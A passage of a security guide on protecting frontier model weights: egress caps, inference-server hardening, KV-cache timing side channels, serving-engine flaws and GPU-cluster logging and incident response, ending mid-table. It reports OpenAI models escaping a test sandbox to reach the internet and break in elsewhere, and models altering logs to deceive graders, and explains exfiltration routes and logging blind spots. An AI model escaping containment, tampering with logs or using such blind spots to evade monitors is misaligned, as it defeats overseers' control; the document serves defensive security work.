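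A public inference service makes the cap much harder to use. A site that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 4 MB/s. That adds up to 2 TB in 5.8 days, or 500 GB in a day and a half. The cap has to be higher than 4 MB/s to avoid cutting off customers during busy periods.

*text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. Capping outbound data at that level would delay a thief by one day. A commenter estimates 1 to 10 TB for both a data centre's daily output and the size of a model. These are rough guesses based on public remarks, but both put daily output and model size at a similar scale.

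Another commenter objected that someone would surely notice if all of OpenAI's requests failed for 24 hours. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity, so the real delay depends on how much spare capacity the cap leaves and how long an obvious attack could continue. The post's author agreed. If the example site has a cap of 64 Mbit/s, twice its average traffic, stealing the full weights takes 5.8 days using only the spare half, or 2.9 days using the whole cap and blocking legitimate traffic.

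The four bytes cover only the text. Many services stream answers one token at a time and wrap each token in formatting. If each wrapped token takes 200 bytes, the site sends 200 MB/s, and 2 TB leaves in under three hours. The operator can fix this fairly easily by sending bare tokens across the boundary and adding the formatting at a gateway outside.

### Sending less across the boundary

The operator can also reduce the amount of text that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs inside it, for example by combining results or removing a model's reasoning before sending the answer. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic to one-eleventh. The example site then needs 64 days to send 2 TB of legitimate output, so its cap can be far lower. They also suggest that a protected model could send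 out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

Compression offers similar savings because text is easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how small text can get. Ordinary compression reduces it to about a third of its size. A language model does better because it can predict the next word, and the words it predicts well take up very little space. A small model reduced real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their size, and to about 10 percent with add-ons trained for particular subjects. At 10 percent, the 5.8 days in the example become 58.

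With this method, the gateway outside has to run the same small model to restore the text, and both sides' calculations must match exactly, or the answer comes out garbled. This requires a lot of extra computing for a busy service.

*text compression can help secure model weights* also tests a more extreme method. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the large model inside answers, so only ten bits leave. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the large one contributed little. The paper says the method isn't ready for production.

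A thief could also hide data in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced each answer. This is meant to catch thieves or force them to leak the data very slowly, because a hidden message can't contain more information than the random variation in the model's answers.

### Moving weights between sites

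Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft the cap is meant to prevent. A company that sends a new 2 TB version to five inference sites every week transfers 10 TB a week, an average of 132 Mbit/s. Under a cap of 10 Mbit/s, a single copy would take 18.5 days.

Training across several sites is harder still. At each step, each site usually computes an adjustment for every weight, and the sites exchange these adjustments. With a trillion weights and two bytes per adjustment, each exchange is 2 TB, as large as the model. At one step every five seconds, a site would have to send 3.2 terabits a second.

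These transfers are usually exempted from the cap, but the exemption should be narrow because a thief could use an uncapped path to steal the weights. It can apply only to a separate link between two named sites, which opens after two people approve a particular transfer and closes once the expected number of bytes has passed. The sending site encrypts the files with a key that only the destination can obtain, so someone who takes over the link gets only encrypted data.

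Thiergart and colleagues allow no such link between enclaves, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is faster than it sounds. A courier who delivers a 2 TB disk within a day averages 185 Mbit/s, and one who delivers a complete 14 TB checkpoint in that time averages 1.3 Gbit/s. The key should travel separately, and the key service should release it only after the disk has arrived and the receiving hardware has passed attestation. Staff at both ends also have to count the disks, since one that goes missing on the way might otherwise go unnoticed.

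Disks work well for moving new versions of a model, but they rule out training methods that exchange data at every step. The draft mentions one speculative alternative, in which several sites train separately and exchange their adjustments by disk once a day, but it does not establish whether this would work well enough. It also lists as an open question whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a leading state. If they could, the disks would be unnecessary.

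### What is small enough to get past a cap

A cap protects only large files. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, which can leave in under four hours at 10 Mbit/s, or in under one hour if the model is quantised to four bits. Adapters, the add-on files that change how a larger model behaves, are smaller still, and a company may keep one secret even when the underlying model is public. *Text compression can help secure model weights* puts adapters at 10 to 200 MB and estimates that they could leave in 20 minutes to eight hours under a cap sized for a small team's normal traffic.

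RAND notes that a model's architecture is also far smaller than its weights. Training methods and passwords left in source code are far smaller too. At 10 Mbit/s, a 40-character access key takes 32 microseconds to leave, so limiting transfer speed doesn't protect it. For all of these, the company has to rely on access restrictions, destination allowlists and keeping secrets out of code.

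## Securing inference servers that hold weights and answer outside requests

Public inference sites are the only places where a company keeps copies of its weights and also has to accept requests from strangers. They are also the part of the work most familiar to a cloud engineer, because a public inference service has endpoints, load balancers, access keys and thousands of customers, and an engineer can patch its replicas (identical running copies) a few at a time.

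An inference replica holds the whole model, unlike a web server, which usually holds little data of its own and has database credentials that limit what an intruder can read. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes running a public model with 753 billion parameters on four accelerators, where its compressed weights took up about 465 GB. A service that ran the same model this way on 4,000 accelerators would have 1,000 complete copies, and a thief needs only one. The copies are often spread across many regions and other companies' data centres. For example, customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

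### The path of a request

A request passes through four stages:

1. The gateway attaches the customer's identity to the request. Its usage limits should count tokens as well as requests, because one request with a very long document can cost as much as thousands of short ones.
2. The router, which picks a replica, should accept connections only from the gateway.
3. The serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the model. Its front end turns text and images into tokens, its scheduler decides which requests run next, and its workers, usually one per accelerator, hold the weights. If a model is too large for one server, workers on several hosts exchange messages constantly.
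4. The accelerators process the prompt ("prefill") and then produce the answer ("decode"). Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, explain that arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. Some operators therefore run the two phases on different machines, and the intermediate results of each request have to cross the network.

An inference server should have three trust boundaries. The first is between the internet and the gateway. The second is between the engine's front end and its workers, because a request with a valid key may still contain a malicious image or video. The front end decodes these files, so it should run in a separate container, preferably on a separate host, with no access to the weights. The third is between the model and any system that executes code or commands from its answers. That system should run outside the network that holds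 the weights.

### Customers share the accelerators' memory

The accelerators read the weights again for every token, but a single read can produce a token for each of several dozen customers in little extra time. The engine therefore batches requests from many customers, adding new requests and removing finished ones as it runs.

For each request, the engine also stores a KV cache of "keys" and "values", intermediate numbers that the model computes for every token and needs again for each later one. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 such numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, would need about 328 KB per token, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The engine divides the cache into blocks, places them wherever the accelerators have free memory, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request.

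Only the engine's software separates customers in the same batch. A mistake in the table could put part of one customer's conversation into another's answer. To look for such mistakes, an engineer can send requests from two test accounts, each with its own random strings in the prompts, and search each account's answers for the other's strings. The test should run at full load and cancel many requests halfway, because the engine then has to reassign blocks quickly.

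Someone who obtains a KV cache and the model may be able to reconstruct the prompt, so copies of the cache in host memory, on disk or in transit between machines need the same protection as the customer's text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company keeps customers' cached data only in memory.

### How timing can reveal another customer's prompt

Many prompts start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or a contract that someone asks several questions about. Engines keep the KV cache of recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same tokens, which saves most of the prefill. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the effect using a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 and a prefix of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cached prefix and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

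If customers share a KV cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess, and time the response. A fast first token suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin et al., 2025) lists earlier attacks that recovered prompts this way, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token.

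By default, vLLM reuses the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess 16 tokens of free text at once, which is impractical. Addagada points out that this doesn't protect prompts built from a template. If a bank's application always sends the same sentence with a different account number, an attacker who knows the sentence can check with one request whether the service recently handled a particular account.

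The timing difference isn't always visible. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of several models, it grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and shrank on faster accelerators. At high request rates, queuing and batching delays hid it almost completely. Large models are therefore most exposed at quiet hours, and an engineer who tests only at peak times could miss the leak.

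### One cache per customer, or one for everyone

The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. The engine identifies each block by a hash of its tokens and the previous block's hash. If it includes a different secret value, called a salt, in each customer's first hash, every later hash changes too, so customers can't match each other's blocks. vLLM has a setting for this. The gateway should derive the salt from the authenticated account and a secret key, and ignore any salt the customer supplies. Semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, need a separate index for each customer because salting doesn't help with them.

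Separate caches make some answers slower to start, because the engine has to reprocess text that another customer has already sent. Chu and colleagues measured an increase in the time to the first token of 2.3 to 8.9 percent on a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3 to 38.9 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, report a median increase of about 45 percent on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. On smaller models, they report that the delay grows to several times its original length as load rises. Both teams propose alternatives to separate caches, so they have some interest in showing that separation slows responses a lot.

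How much reuse is lost by separating customers' caches depends mainly on how much text different customers have in common. In one set of conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users was 25 percent and reuse within a single user's prompts was 7 percent. In another, the figures were 9 and 31 percent. Coding agents resend a long history at every step, so most of their reuse is within one customer. Peng and colleagues found that one developer's agent got 99.3 percent of its input tokens from Anthropic's cache over four weeks. Anthropic keeps organisations' caches separate, and Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes separate caches for each customer project that uses Anthropic's models there. One developer is a small sample, but separation evidently prevented little reuse in that case.

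Researchers have proposed several compromises:

- Pennas and colleagues let users share a prefix until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, then isolate it. This reduced delays by up to 30 percent compared with separate caches. An attacker whose first guess is correct still succeeds, which they estimate is possible for about 3 percent of prompts.
- Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache but count how many different continuations people try after a sensitive prefix. Above a limit, the gateway delays answers so that a cached prefix looks like an uncached one, while the accelerators carry on with other work. The first few guesses can still leak something.
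- Addagada would share the opening that all customers have in common and add the salt where their prompts begin to differ. In one example, this would keep about 93 percent of the speed gain. That figure is a calculation, and vLLM's current setting can only salt the whole prompt.

Separate caches are the safer default for a service with outside customers until someone has tested one of these designs in production. Sharing a cache is easier to justify within a company that trusts all its staff, though its legal or personnel department may object.

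### Dividing one accelerator among several users

A small model may need only part of an accelerator, so operators sometimes put several models or customers on the same chip. Some ways of sharing a chip isolate users much better than others.

| Arrangement | What each user has separately | What users still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator | All the chip's compute, cache and memory | The host and its driver, if other jobs run on the same server |
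| Hardware partitions (NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | A fixed share of compute, cache and memory; most crashes affect only one partition | The driver, some firmware, power and the connection to the host |
| Time-sharing | Its own memory addresses, and a turn on the chip | Everything else; one user can fill the memory, and a crash may affect the others |

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into as many as seven partitions. In 2023, researchers found that partitions on an A100 still shared part of the hardware that translates memory addresses, and that two cooperating programs in different partitions could use it to exchange data. This channel matters little between two teams in the same company, but customers who run their own code should get a whole GPU, especially on the GDDR6 cards that are vulnerable to bit-flip attacks.

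None of these arrangements separates the customers of a frontier model from one another, because the model occupies several whole accelerators and all their requests go through the same engine. A customer who needs hardware separation has to pay for dedicated replicas, which reduces the operator's savings from batching.

### Flaws in serving software

Developers of inference engines have concentrated on speed, and several engines had the same basic flaw. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, covered in The Hacker News (November 2025), traces the flaw to Meta's Llama Stack, which received Python objects over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and opened them with pickle without checking who had sent them. Opening such an object can run code, as with pickle checkpoints. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024, but Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in other engines. SGLang's developers had adapted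 their file from vLLM, according to a comment at the top of it.

The table covers this flaw and several others from 2025 and 2026.

| Software | Cause | Who could exploit it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, messages between hosts | Pickle without authentication | An attacker on the internal network, if one model ran across several hosts on the old V0 engine | None for V0; the newer V1 engine isn't affected |
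| vLLM, transfer of KV caches | Unsafe loading of data on a port open to every network | Anyone who could reach the port | Version 0.8.5 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Pickle without authentication | Anyone who could reach the internal socket | Keyed checksums on messages, May 2025 |
| Modular Max | Pickle without authentication | Anyone who could reach the internal socket | A data-only message format, June 2025 |
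| SGLang | Code copied from vLLM | Anyone who could reach the internal socket | Incomplete when Oligo published its findings |
| Triton (NVIDIA) | An error message revealed the name of internal shared memory, which outside requests could then use | Anyone who could send the server requests | Version 25.07, August 2025 |
| vLLM, video input | A memory error in a video decoder | Anyone who could send video to a model that accepts it | Version 0.14.1, early 2026 |

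Oligo Security counts the first vLLM flaw as fixed because V1 is now the default. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, quotes the maintainers, who decided not to fix V0 because the change would have been invasive and they thought few people used that set-up. A team that still runs V0 across several hosts has to upgrade or rely entirely on its network for protection.

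The flaw in KV-cache transfer is more worrying because an engineer could follow the instructions, have a configuration file that looked correct, and still be exposed. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, operators could specify a private address for the service, but the underlying PyTorch component listened on every interface.

People also disagree about how serious some flaws are. vLLM's main host broadcast data to the other hosts through a socket that any machine on the network could read. In OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment*, the maintainers describe the data as internal state that is of no use to an attacker. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, which appears to cover the same flaw, rates it as important because the socket could expose customers' requests. Closing the port has almost no downside, so an operator can do it whichever assessment is right.

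### Internal ports need authentication too

vLLM's maintainers warn that all communication between hosts is insecure by default and has to stay on an isolated network. The access key offers less protection than its name suggests. It covers only certain paths, and vLLM's documentation lists many other sensitive endpoints on the same server that don't ask for it. The gateway should therefore forward only the paths customers need and reject the rest.

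Every port between workers needs authentication as well as a firewall. An isolated network is necessary, but a port can be open without anyone knowing, as happened with the KV-cache flaw. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, although Oligo didn't say how many. A compromised monitoring agent or log collector may also be inside the isolated network already.

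If the engine can't authenticate its own connections, the engineer can send them through mutual TLS proxies or an encrypted tunnel between the hosts of one replica. Each replica should have its own credentials, or an intruder in one could send commands to the others. RDMA traffic bypasses these proxies and still depends on the back-end network's partitions for isolation.

To test the result, the engineer can list every port a host listens on, then try to connect to each one from the gateway, another replica and the monitoring system. The engineer has to repeat the test after each engine upgrade because new versions often add ports.

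### Checking that the answers came from the right model

Authentication keeps strangers from sending messages to the workers, but an intruder inside the service might alter an answer before it is sent or quietly replace the model. Either could do a lot of damage if the answers go to an agent that runs commands, or if the company trains its next model on them.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, but it didn't publish the design. In a typical scheme, the sender signs the tokens together with the request's identifier, and the receiver verifies the signature before using the tokens. The check exposes any change made after signing, whether by an attacker or a fault. Anthropic's signatures have caught one problem so far, which the company describes as an extremely rare and benign integrity glitch. The checks can therefore detect a real error, but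 one accidental error is little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker.

A compromised server can sign anything, so a signature doesn't prove that the right model produced the answer. Anthropic has therefore also built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it wants strong assurance about the tokens and thinks a formal proof is only one way to get it.

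Anthropic hasn't explained how the prototype works. One possible method is to rerun a sample of requests on a trusted machine and check whether the known weights would plausibly have produced the same tokens. The checker can process a whole answer in parallel, as in prefill, so checking an answer takes less time than generating it. The checker must tolerate small differences, because the chips round numbers differently depending on which other requests are in the batch.

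Suppose the operator checks 1 percent of answers and each check is reliable. If an intruder has replaced the model on one server, the operator has a 95 percent chance of noticing within about 300 answers from that server. If the intruder changes a single important answer, the chance of noticing is 1 percent. Because sampling will usually miss a targeted change, it may be worth checking every answer to the most sensitive requests, such as those that control internal agents.

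### Checklist for placing weights at a new site

The site should pass its tests before it receives valuable weights. The tests can use a public model of about the same size, which uses the same hosts, ports and storage but isn't worth stealing. For models from outside the company, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checksums or digital signatures and a trial in an isolated environment. Both are just as useful for a company's own model at an unfamiliar site.

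| Requirement | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for every layer | A list signed by both companies, with a named contact for the firmware, hosts, network, engine and keys |
| Only approved people can reach the hosts | The partner's current access list, and a failed login by someone who isn't on it |
| The hardware and firmware are the expected ones | Attestation results for every accelerator, and a record of the key service refusing a host with old firmware |
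| The site loads only genuine weights | A log entry showing that the loader rejected a file with one altered byte |
| The site has its own key | After the team withdraws the test key, a restarted replica can't load the model |
| The engine has no known serious flaws | Its exact version, compared with current advisories, and an agreed deadline for urgent patches |
| Outsiders reach only the gateway | Port scans from the internet, a customer account and a neighbouring host |
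| Workers reject unknown senders | Failed connections from another replica and from a host without credentials |
| Customers can't detect each other's prompts | Two test accounts send the same long prompt at a quiet hour, and the second account's first token is as slow as the first account's |
| Other users can't run code on the accelerators | The scheduler's settings, and a rejected request to share a device |
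| Weights can't leave quickly | A timed upload of random data through every exit, which should match the cap |
| The gateway notices altered answers | It rejects a test answer in which someone has changed one token |
| The company can withdraw the model | A timed rehearsal that stops the replicas, erases local disks and accelerator memory, and accounts for every copy |

When a model runs in another company's data centre, confidential computing can add protection against the site's administrators if the hardware supports it for the whole model. If it doesn't, the contract and the operator's procedures have to provide that protection, and the model's owner should decide whether it trusts them enough for that model.

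Some partners will refuse a few of these tests, particularly port scans and visits by the customer's engineers. A recent report from an independent auditor may be an acceptable substitute if it covers the same hosts. A general security certificate usually isn't, because it may not mention the accelerators. If the partner refuses the tests and has no acceptable report, the company can still use the site for a less valuable model.

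## Logging, detection and incident response on GPU clusters

On 19 July 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual calls to an identity system. The calls involved the roles that OpenAI's research environment used for Artifactory, the company's internal package store. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this alert started the company's response to the break-ins by its own models. By the next day, investigators had found signs of a link to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

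Most cloud security teams already collect the kind of log that triggered that alert. On a GPU cluster, they need to keep those logs, add several new ones, and accept that some traffic produces no logs.

### Logs to keep and logs to add

| Source | Familiar or new | What it records | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Familiar | Logins, role changes, temporary grants | Jobs that run under a researcher's own account look like the researcher |
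| Kubernetes audit log | Familiar | Who created or changed pods, roles and policies | Slurm clusters need the scheduler's own records instead |
| Storage access log | Familiar | Which account read which files, and how much | Many parallel file systems don't log reads by default |
| Front-end flow log | Familiar | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | It contains no back-end RDMA traffic |
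| Subnet manager | New | Blocked partition keys, false GUIDs, new devices | On a rented cluster, the provider has it |
| Accelerator telemetry | New | Load, power, temperature, memory errors | It usually passes through the host, where root can falsify it |
| BMC log | New | Logins, power changes, firmware updates | The BMC stores little and overwrites old entries |
| Job records | New | Owner, container image, hosts, start and end times | Teams often keep them only for billing |

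Investigators need job records to interpret the other logs. A flow log may show that a host sent 40 GB at 3 a.m., but that host may have run three people's jobs that day. The job record shows whose job was running then and which image it used. A company that rents its cluster should make sure its contract guarantees access to the provider's subnet manager and BMC logs, because asking for them during an incident takes too long.

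Ordinary security software covers only part of a GPU server. In *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, Gould (2026) notes that this software watches processes on the CPU, and describes malware called CoffeeLoader that decrypts itself on the GPU to avoid it. The gap is real, although Gould has a commercial interest in it because his employer is building a detection product for GPUs.

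Logs should be sent off the host within seconds. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. A sensible minimum for keeping logs is 90 days, because about eight weeks passed between the first known escape from OpenAI's test environment in late May and the investigation in July.

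### The missing record of RDMA transfers

Because RDMA bypasses the operating system, a host has nothing to log when another machine reads its memory. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a thief could exploit this. After breaking into a host, the thief connects to it from another machine and reads its memory directly. Unlike an upload over the front-end network, this leaves no trace in software logs.

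The remedy was to do the logging in a programmable switch, which picked out the packets that start a transfer and copied their connection number, memory address and operation type to a logging server. It ignored the data packets that followed. The whole system, which also blocked forged packets, made requests take about 3 percent longer and reduced throughput by 1 percent or less.

Bedrock worked only with RoCE and was tested on a single switch with 25 Gbit/s cards. It would be hard to adopt today, partly because the switch used Intel's Tofino chip. Intel has stopped developing new generations of Tofino, though it said it would keep selling and supporting the existing ones. The volume of data has also grown. If 16,000 cards each run at 400 Gbit/s and a typical request moves 1 MB, the cluster makes 800 million requests a second, which at 32 bytes per log entry produces 2.2 petabytes of logs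 a day.

Newer libraries make the problem worse because they let the GPU start transfers itself, without calling any host software that a tool could intercept. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) observes these transfers. The GPU starts a transfer by writing to a "doorbell" on the network card. SigmaTrace replaces the doorbell with a page of ordinary memory, and a CPU thread watches the page, records each write and passes it on to the card.

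For host-initiated transfers, SigmaTrace's lighter modes slowed communication by less than 2 percent, while its full mode slowed it by 8 to 13 percent with small messages on 32 hosts. For GPU-initiated transfers, reading every request increased latency by 22 to 46 percent in a deliberately severe test. A benchmark on 32 hosts produced from 3.5 MB of data, when only totals were recorded, to 81 GB with detailed records.

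SigmaTrace is a performance-debugging tool that loads into the job it observes. A thief can run a program without it, so it can't serve as a security log. It could still help investigators learn what a legitimate job normally does.

For security, recording new connections is more practical than recording transfers. Host software still has to set up each RDMA connection, and Bedrock showed that a small program in the Linux kernel can monitor this while adding only 1 percent to the set-up time. A training job normally makes most of its connections in the first few minutes, so a new connection to a host outside the job on the twelfth day is worth investigating. An attacker with root access can disable the program on one host, but the host at the other end will have its own record unless the attacker controls that one too. Byte counts collected from the switch ports every few seconds add a second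 source of evidence that the host can't alter.

### What a monitoring agent costs

A log-collection agent on a training host can briefly stall the processes that feed the accelerators. Suppose each of 2,048 hosts has a 0.1 percent chance of stalling in any training step, and one stalled host delays the whole step. The chance that no host stalls is 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or about 13 percent, so about 87 percent of steps are delayed. If a step takes five seconds and a stall lasts a tenth of a second, the run loses about 1.7 percent of its time. On two test hosts, the same agent would delay about one step in 500, which probably nobody would notice.

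For fewer than 1 percent of steps to be delayed, each host can stall at most about once in 200,000 steps, or once every 12 days. An engineer can test this on a small group of hosts. If they complete a combined total of about 610,000 steps without a stall, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the agent meets the target. Sixteen hosts can complete the test over a weekend, in 53 hours.

The effort is worthwhile, because a 1 percent slowdown over a six-week run wastes as much computing time as stopping the cluster for ten hours. There are several ways to collect evidence more cheaply:

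- Reserve a core or two on each host for the agent. Large servers usually have some to spare, though the agent still shares memory and disks with the job.
- Collect on the network card, if it has its own processors. Root on the host then can't easily switch the collection off, but the card becomes another computer to secure.
- Log rare events and sample the rest. After its first few minutes, a healthy training job starts few new programs, so recording every program that starts costs little.
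- Log fully on login and storage servers. They don't run in lockstep, and a thief who wants a checkpoint has to use at least one of them in most cases.

If all hosts collect their logs at the same moment, once every thousand steps, their stalls overlap and delay only one step in a thousand.

However, the hosts should not all send their results at that moment. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a telemetry service that made every host in its clusters send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane. Thousands of hosts sent them at once and took down the control plane in most of the large clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that a trial in a staging cluster had shown no problem because only clusters above a certain size were affected. Engineers found the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the service because they needed the overloaded control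 plane to do so. Full recovery took more than four hours.

Operators should roll out new telemetry collectors to large clusters in stages. Responders also need an emergency route to the control plane because an attacker could lock them out of it. OpenAI said it would build such a route.

### A baseline for irregular work

Many detection tools learn what each person usually does and raise an alert when that changes. This works for an accountant, but a researcher may read 50 GB one week and 14 TB the next because her experiment has changed. A tool that compares her activity with her past activity will either raise constant alerts or learn to accept anything.

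A job's behavior is easier to predict than a person's. An engineer can work out from the scheduler's record what a training job on 2,000 hosts with a 14 TB checkpoint should do. It reads up to 14 TB from storage when it resumes, and each host writes about 7 GB every hour. Back-end traffic stays among the job's hosts and its storage, and almost nothing goes to the internet. The detection system should take these facts from the scheduler and the container image where it can, because an attacker who submits a job can write anything in its description.

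Hosts in the same job also provide a baseline for one another, but alert thresholds have to be generous. When Baydamirli and Unat traced a 671-billion-parameter model running on four hosts, the busiest host sent 2.13 times as much data as the quietest, which they attributed to an uneven distribution of tokens. A rule that flagged any host sending twice as much as its neighbours would have raised an alert about a healthy service.

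Conventional baselines work best for supporting services, which do the same things every day. The alert in July concerned roles that belonged to one such service, a package store. Other events are suspicious without a baseline. A training host has no legitimate reason to contact the BMC network or start a subnet manager, whatever its researcher is studying. No user or job has a legitimate reason to access a decoy, such as an unused fake checkpoint with a tempting name. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind.

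### Three detections and their false alarms

| Detection | Harmless causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| An account that has never read frontier weights reads more than a tenth of a checkpoint in a day | A new evaluation pipeline, or a researcher on the first day of a grant | Whether an approved grant covers this model |
| A switch blocks packets with the wrong partition key | A process left over from a job that has just moved, or a newly replaced card | Whether the scheduler changed the host's partition in the past few minutes |
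| Accelerators draw full power with no job scheduled | A hardware test, or a crashed job that hasn't released the GPU | Whether the host is on the maintenance list |

The first rule fails if every job has its own identity, because every account is then new. It should track the person or project behind each job and add up reads over several days, because a thief could otherwise stay below the limit by reading slowly.

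The pattern of partition mismatches matters more than their number. A leftover process tries one old key repeatedly until someone kills it, while a host that tries many different keys is probably being used to look for a way into other jobs.

The third rule works best with power readings from the BMC, since an attacker with root can falsify the host's own readings. The rule would catch a miner that runs outside the scheduler, but not one that runs inside an approved job, which an attacker who reaches a Ray cluster could set up. Catching a miner inside an approved job requires comparing the programs on the host with those in the approved container image.

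Even accurate rules produce too many alerts at this scale. Checking 2,000 hosts once a minute makes 2.88 million checks a day, so a rule that is wrong once in 10,000 checks raises 288 false alarms a day. Requiring the condition to last ten minutes before alerting removes most of them but delays real alerts by ten minutes.

People who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Those warnings concerned training quality, but security analysts are likely to make the same mistake.

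### More records at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since the summer, OpenAI has been building a common monitoring baseline for identity, networks and control planes across its research environments. It is also adding host sensors to detect activity such as privilege escalation, and automated probes to test whether the detections work. Its plan doesn't mention RDMA or accelerator telemetry.

A separate system monitors what the models themselves do. In August, OpenAI estimated that this system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitored. That is far more than ordinary logging should need, because the system uses other models to examine the activity.

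Anthropic says it has expanded monitoring on its hosts to see unexpected behaviour as it happens. Its plan for comprehensive central records of critical AI development, due on 1 January 2027, was still open when Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October. These records would be a valuable target because they would show a thief where everything is and how the company builds its models.

### Telling faults from attacks

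Large training runs fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and about half of the total to faulty GPUs or their memory. Six interruptions involved silent data corruption, where a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error.

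No security team can investigate a failure every three hours, and nearly all of these failures will be faults rather than attacks. The engineer needs a quick way to pick out the few worth investigating.

Changing the host can help distinguish a hardware fault from an attack, because a fault usually stays with the hardware while an attack usually moves with the software or the account. If the job fails in the same way on a replacement host, the cause is probably in its code, data or network. If the original host still fails when running a standard test image, it probably has a defective part. Altered firmware also stays with the host, so this test can't distinguish it from a defect, and the engineer should also run attestation.

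Error counts on switch ports can help distinguish a bad cable from a forged disconnection. A bad cable usually makes the counts on its port rise. If a connection breaks while they stay flat, a software fault or an attacker becomes more likely. If an engineer suspects corruption, they can repeat the calculation on another host. A different answer points to a faulty chip, while the same wrong answer points to the code or data.

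A failure should go to the security team if it comes with another, independent warning sign, such as an unexplained BMC login, a firmware mismatch or a blocked partition key. It also makes sense to investigate one failure in 50 at random, so that an attacker can't count on every failure being ignored. At Meta's failure rate, that is about one investigation a week.

### Who may stop the run

OpenAI had warnings before the one in July. Its team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Better sensors would not have fixed the failures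 to act.

OpenAI has since set a deadline for responding to serious alerts from its model monitoring. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof of an attack.

A training cluster can use the same rule. The on-call security engineer should have the authority to stop a run without asking anyone, and the research lead should have a say in the discussion but no veto. Both have to agree to this before the run starts, because the cost of stopping makes people hesitate.

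Gould puts the potential revenue from a GPU at $5 to $12 an hour. At those rates, stopping 16,384 GPUs for an hour costs $82,000 to $197,000, and the work since the last checkpoint is also lost. That is a lot for one false alarm, but a tiny fraction of the value of a frontier model. Gould cites no source for his rates, and a company with a long contract or its own hardware may pay much less.

The harm an attacker can do in half an hour depends on the attack. Under a 10 Mbit/s cap on outgoing traffic, a thief can remove 2.25 GB in that time, about a thousandth of a 2 TB model. The cap does not prevent sabotage. The accelerators combine their results at every step, so a single compromised host can affect every weight in the model within seconds. The engineer should stop the run at once if there are signs of tampering with training.

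### One suspect host in a long run

Suppose a job on 2,048 hosts is in its third week when one host tries to reach the BMC network. The engineer first confirms this in the switch's flow log, which the host can't falsify. The job needs the host's RDMA connections but not much else, so the engineer can block the host's front-end traffic except to the scheduler, storage and key service, and close any open shells. The job continues while the team looks for an innocent explanation.

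If the team finds none within 30 minutes, it has to remove the host, which stops the job. Much of the evidence disappears soon afterwards:

| When it disappears | Evidence |
|---|---|
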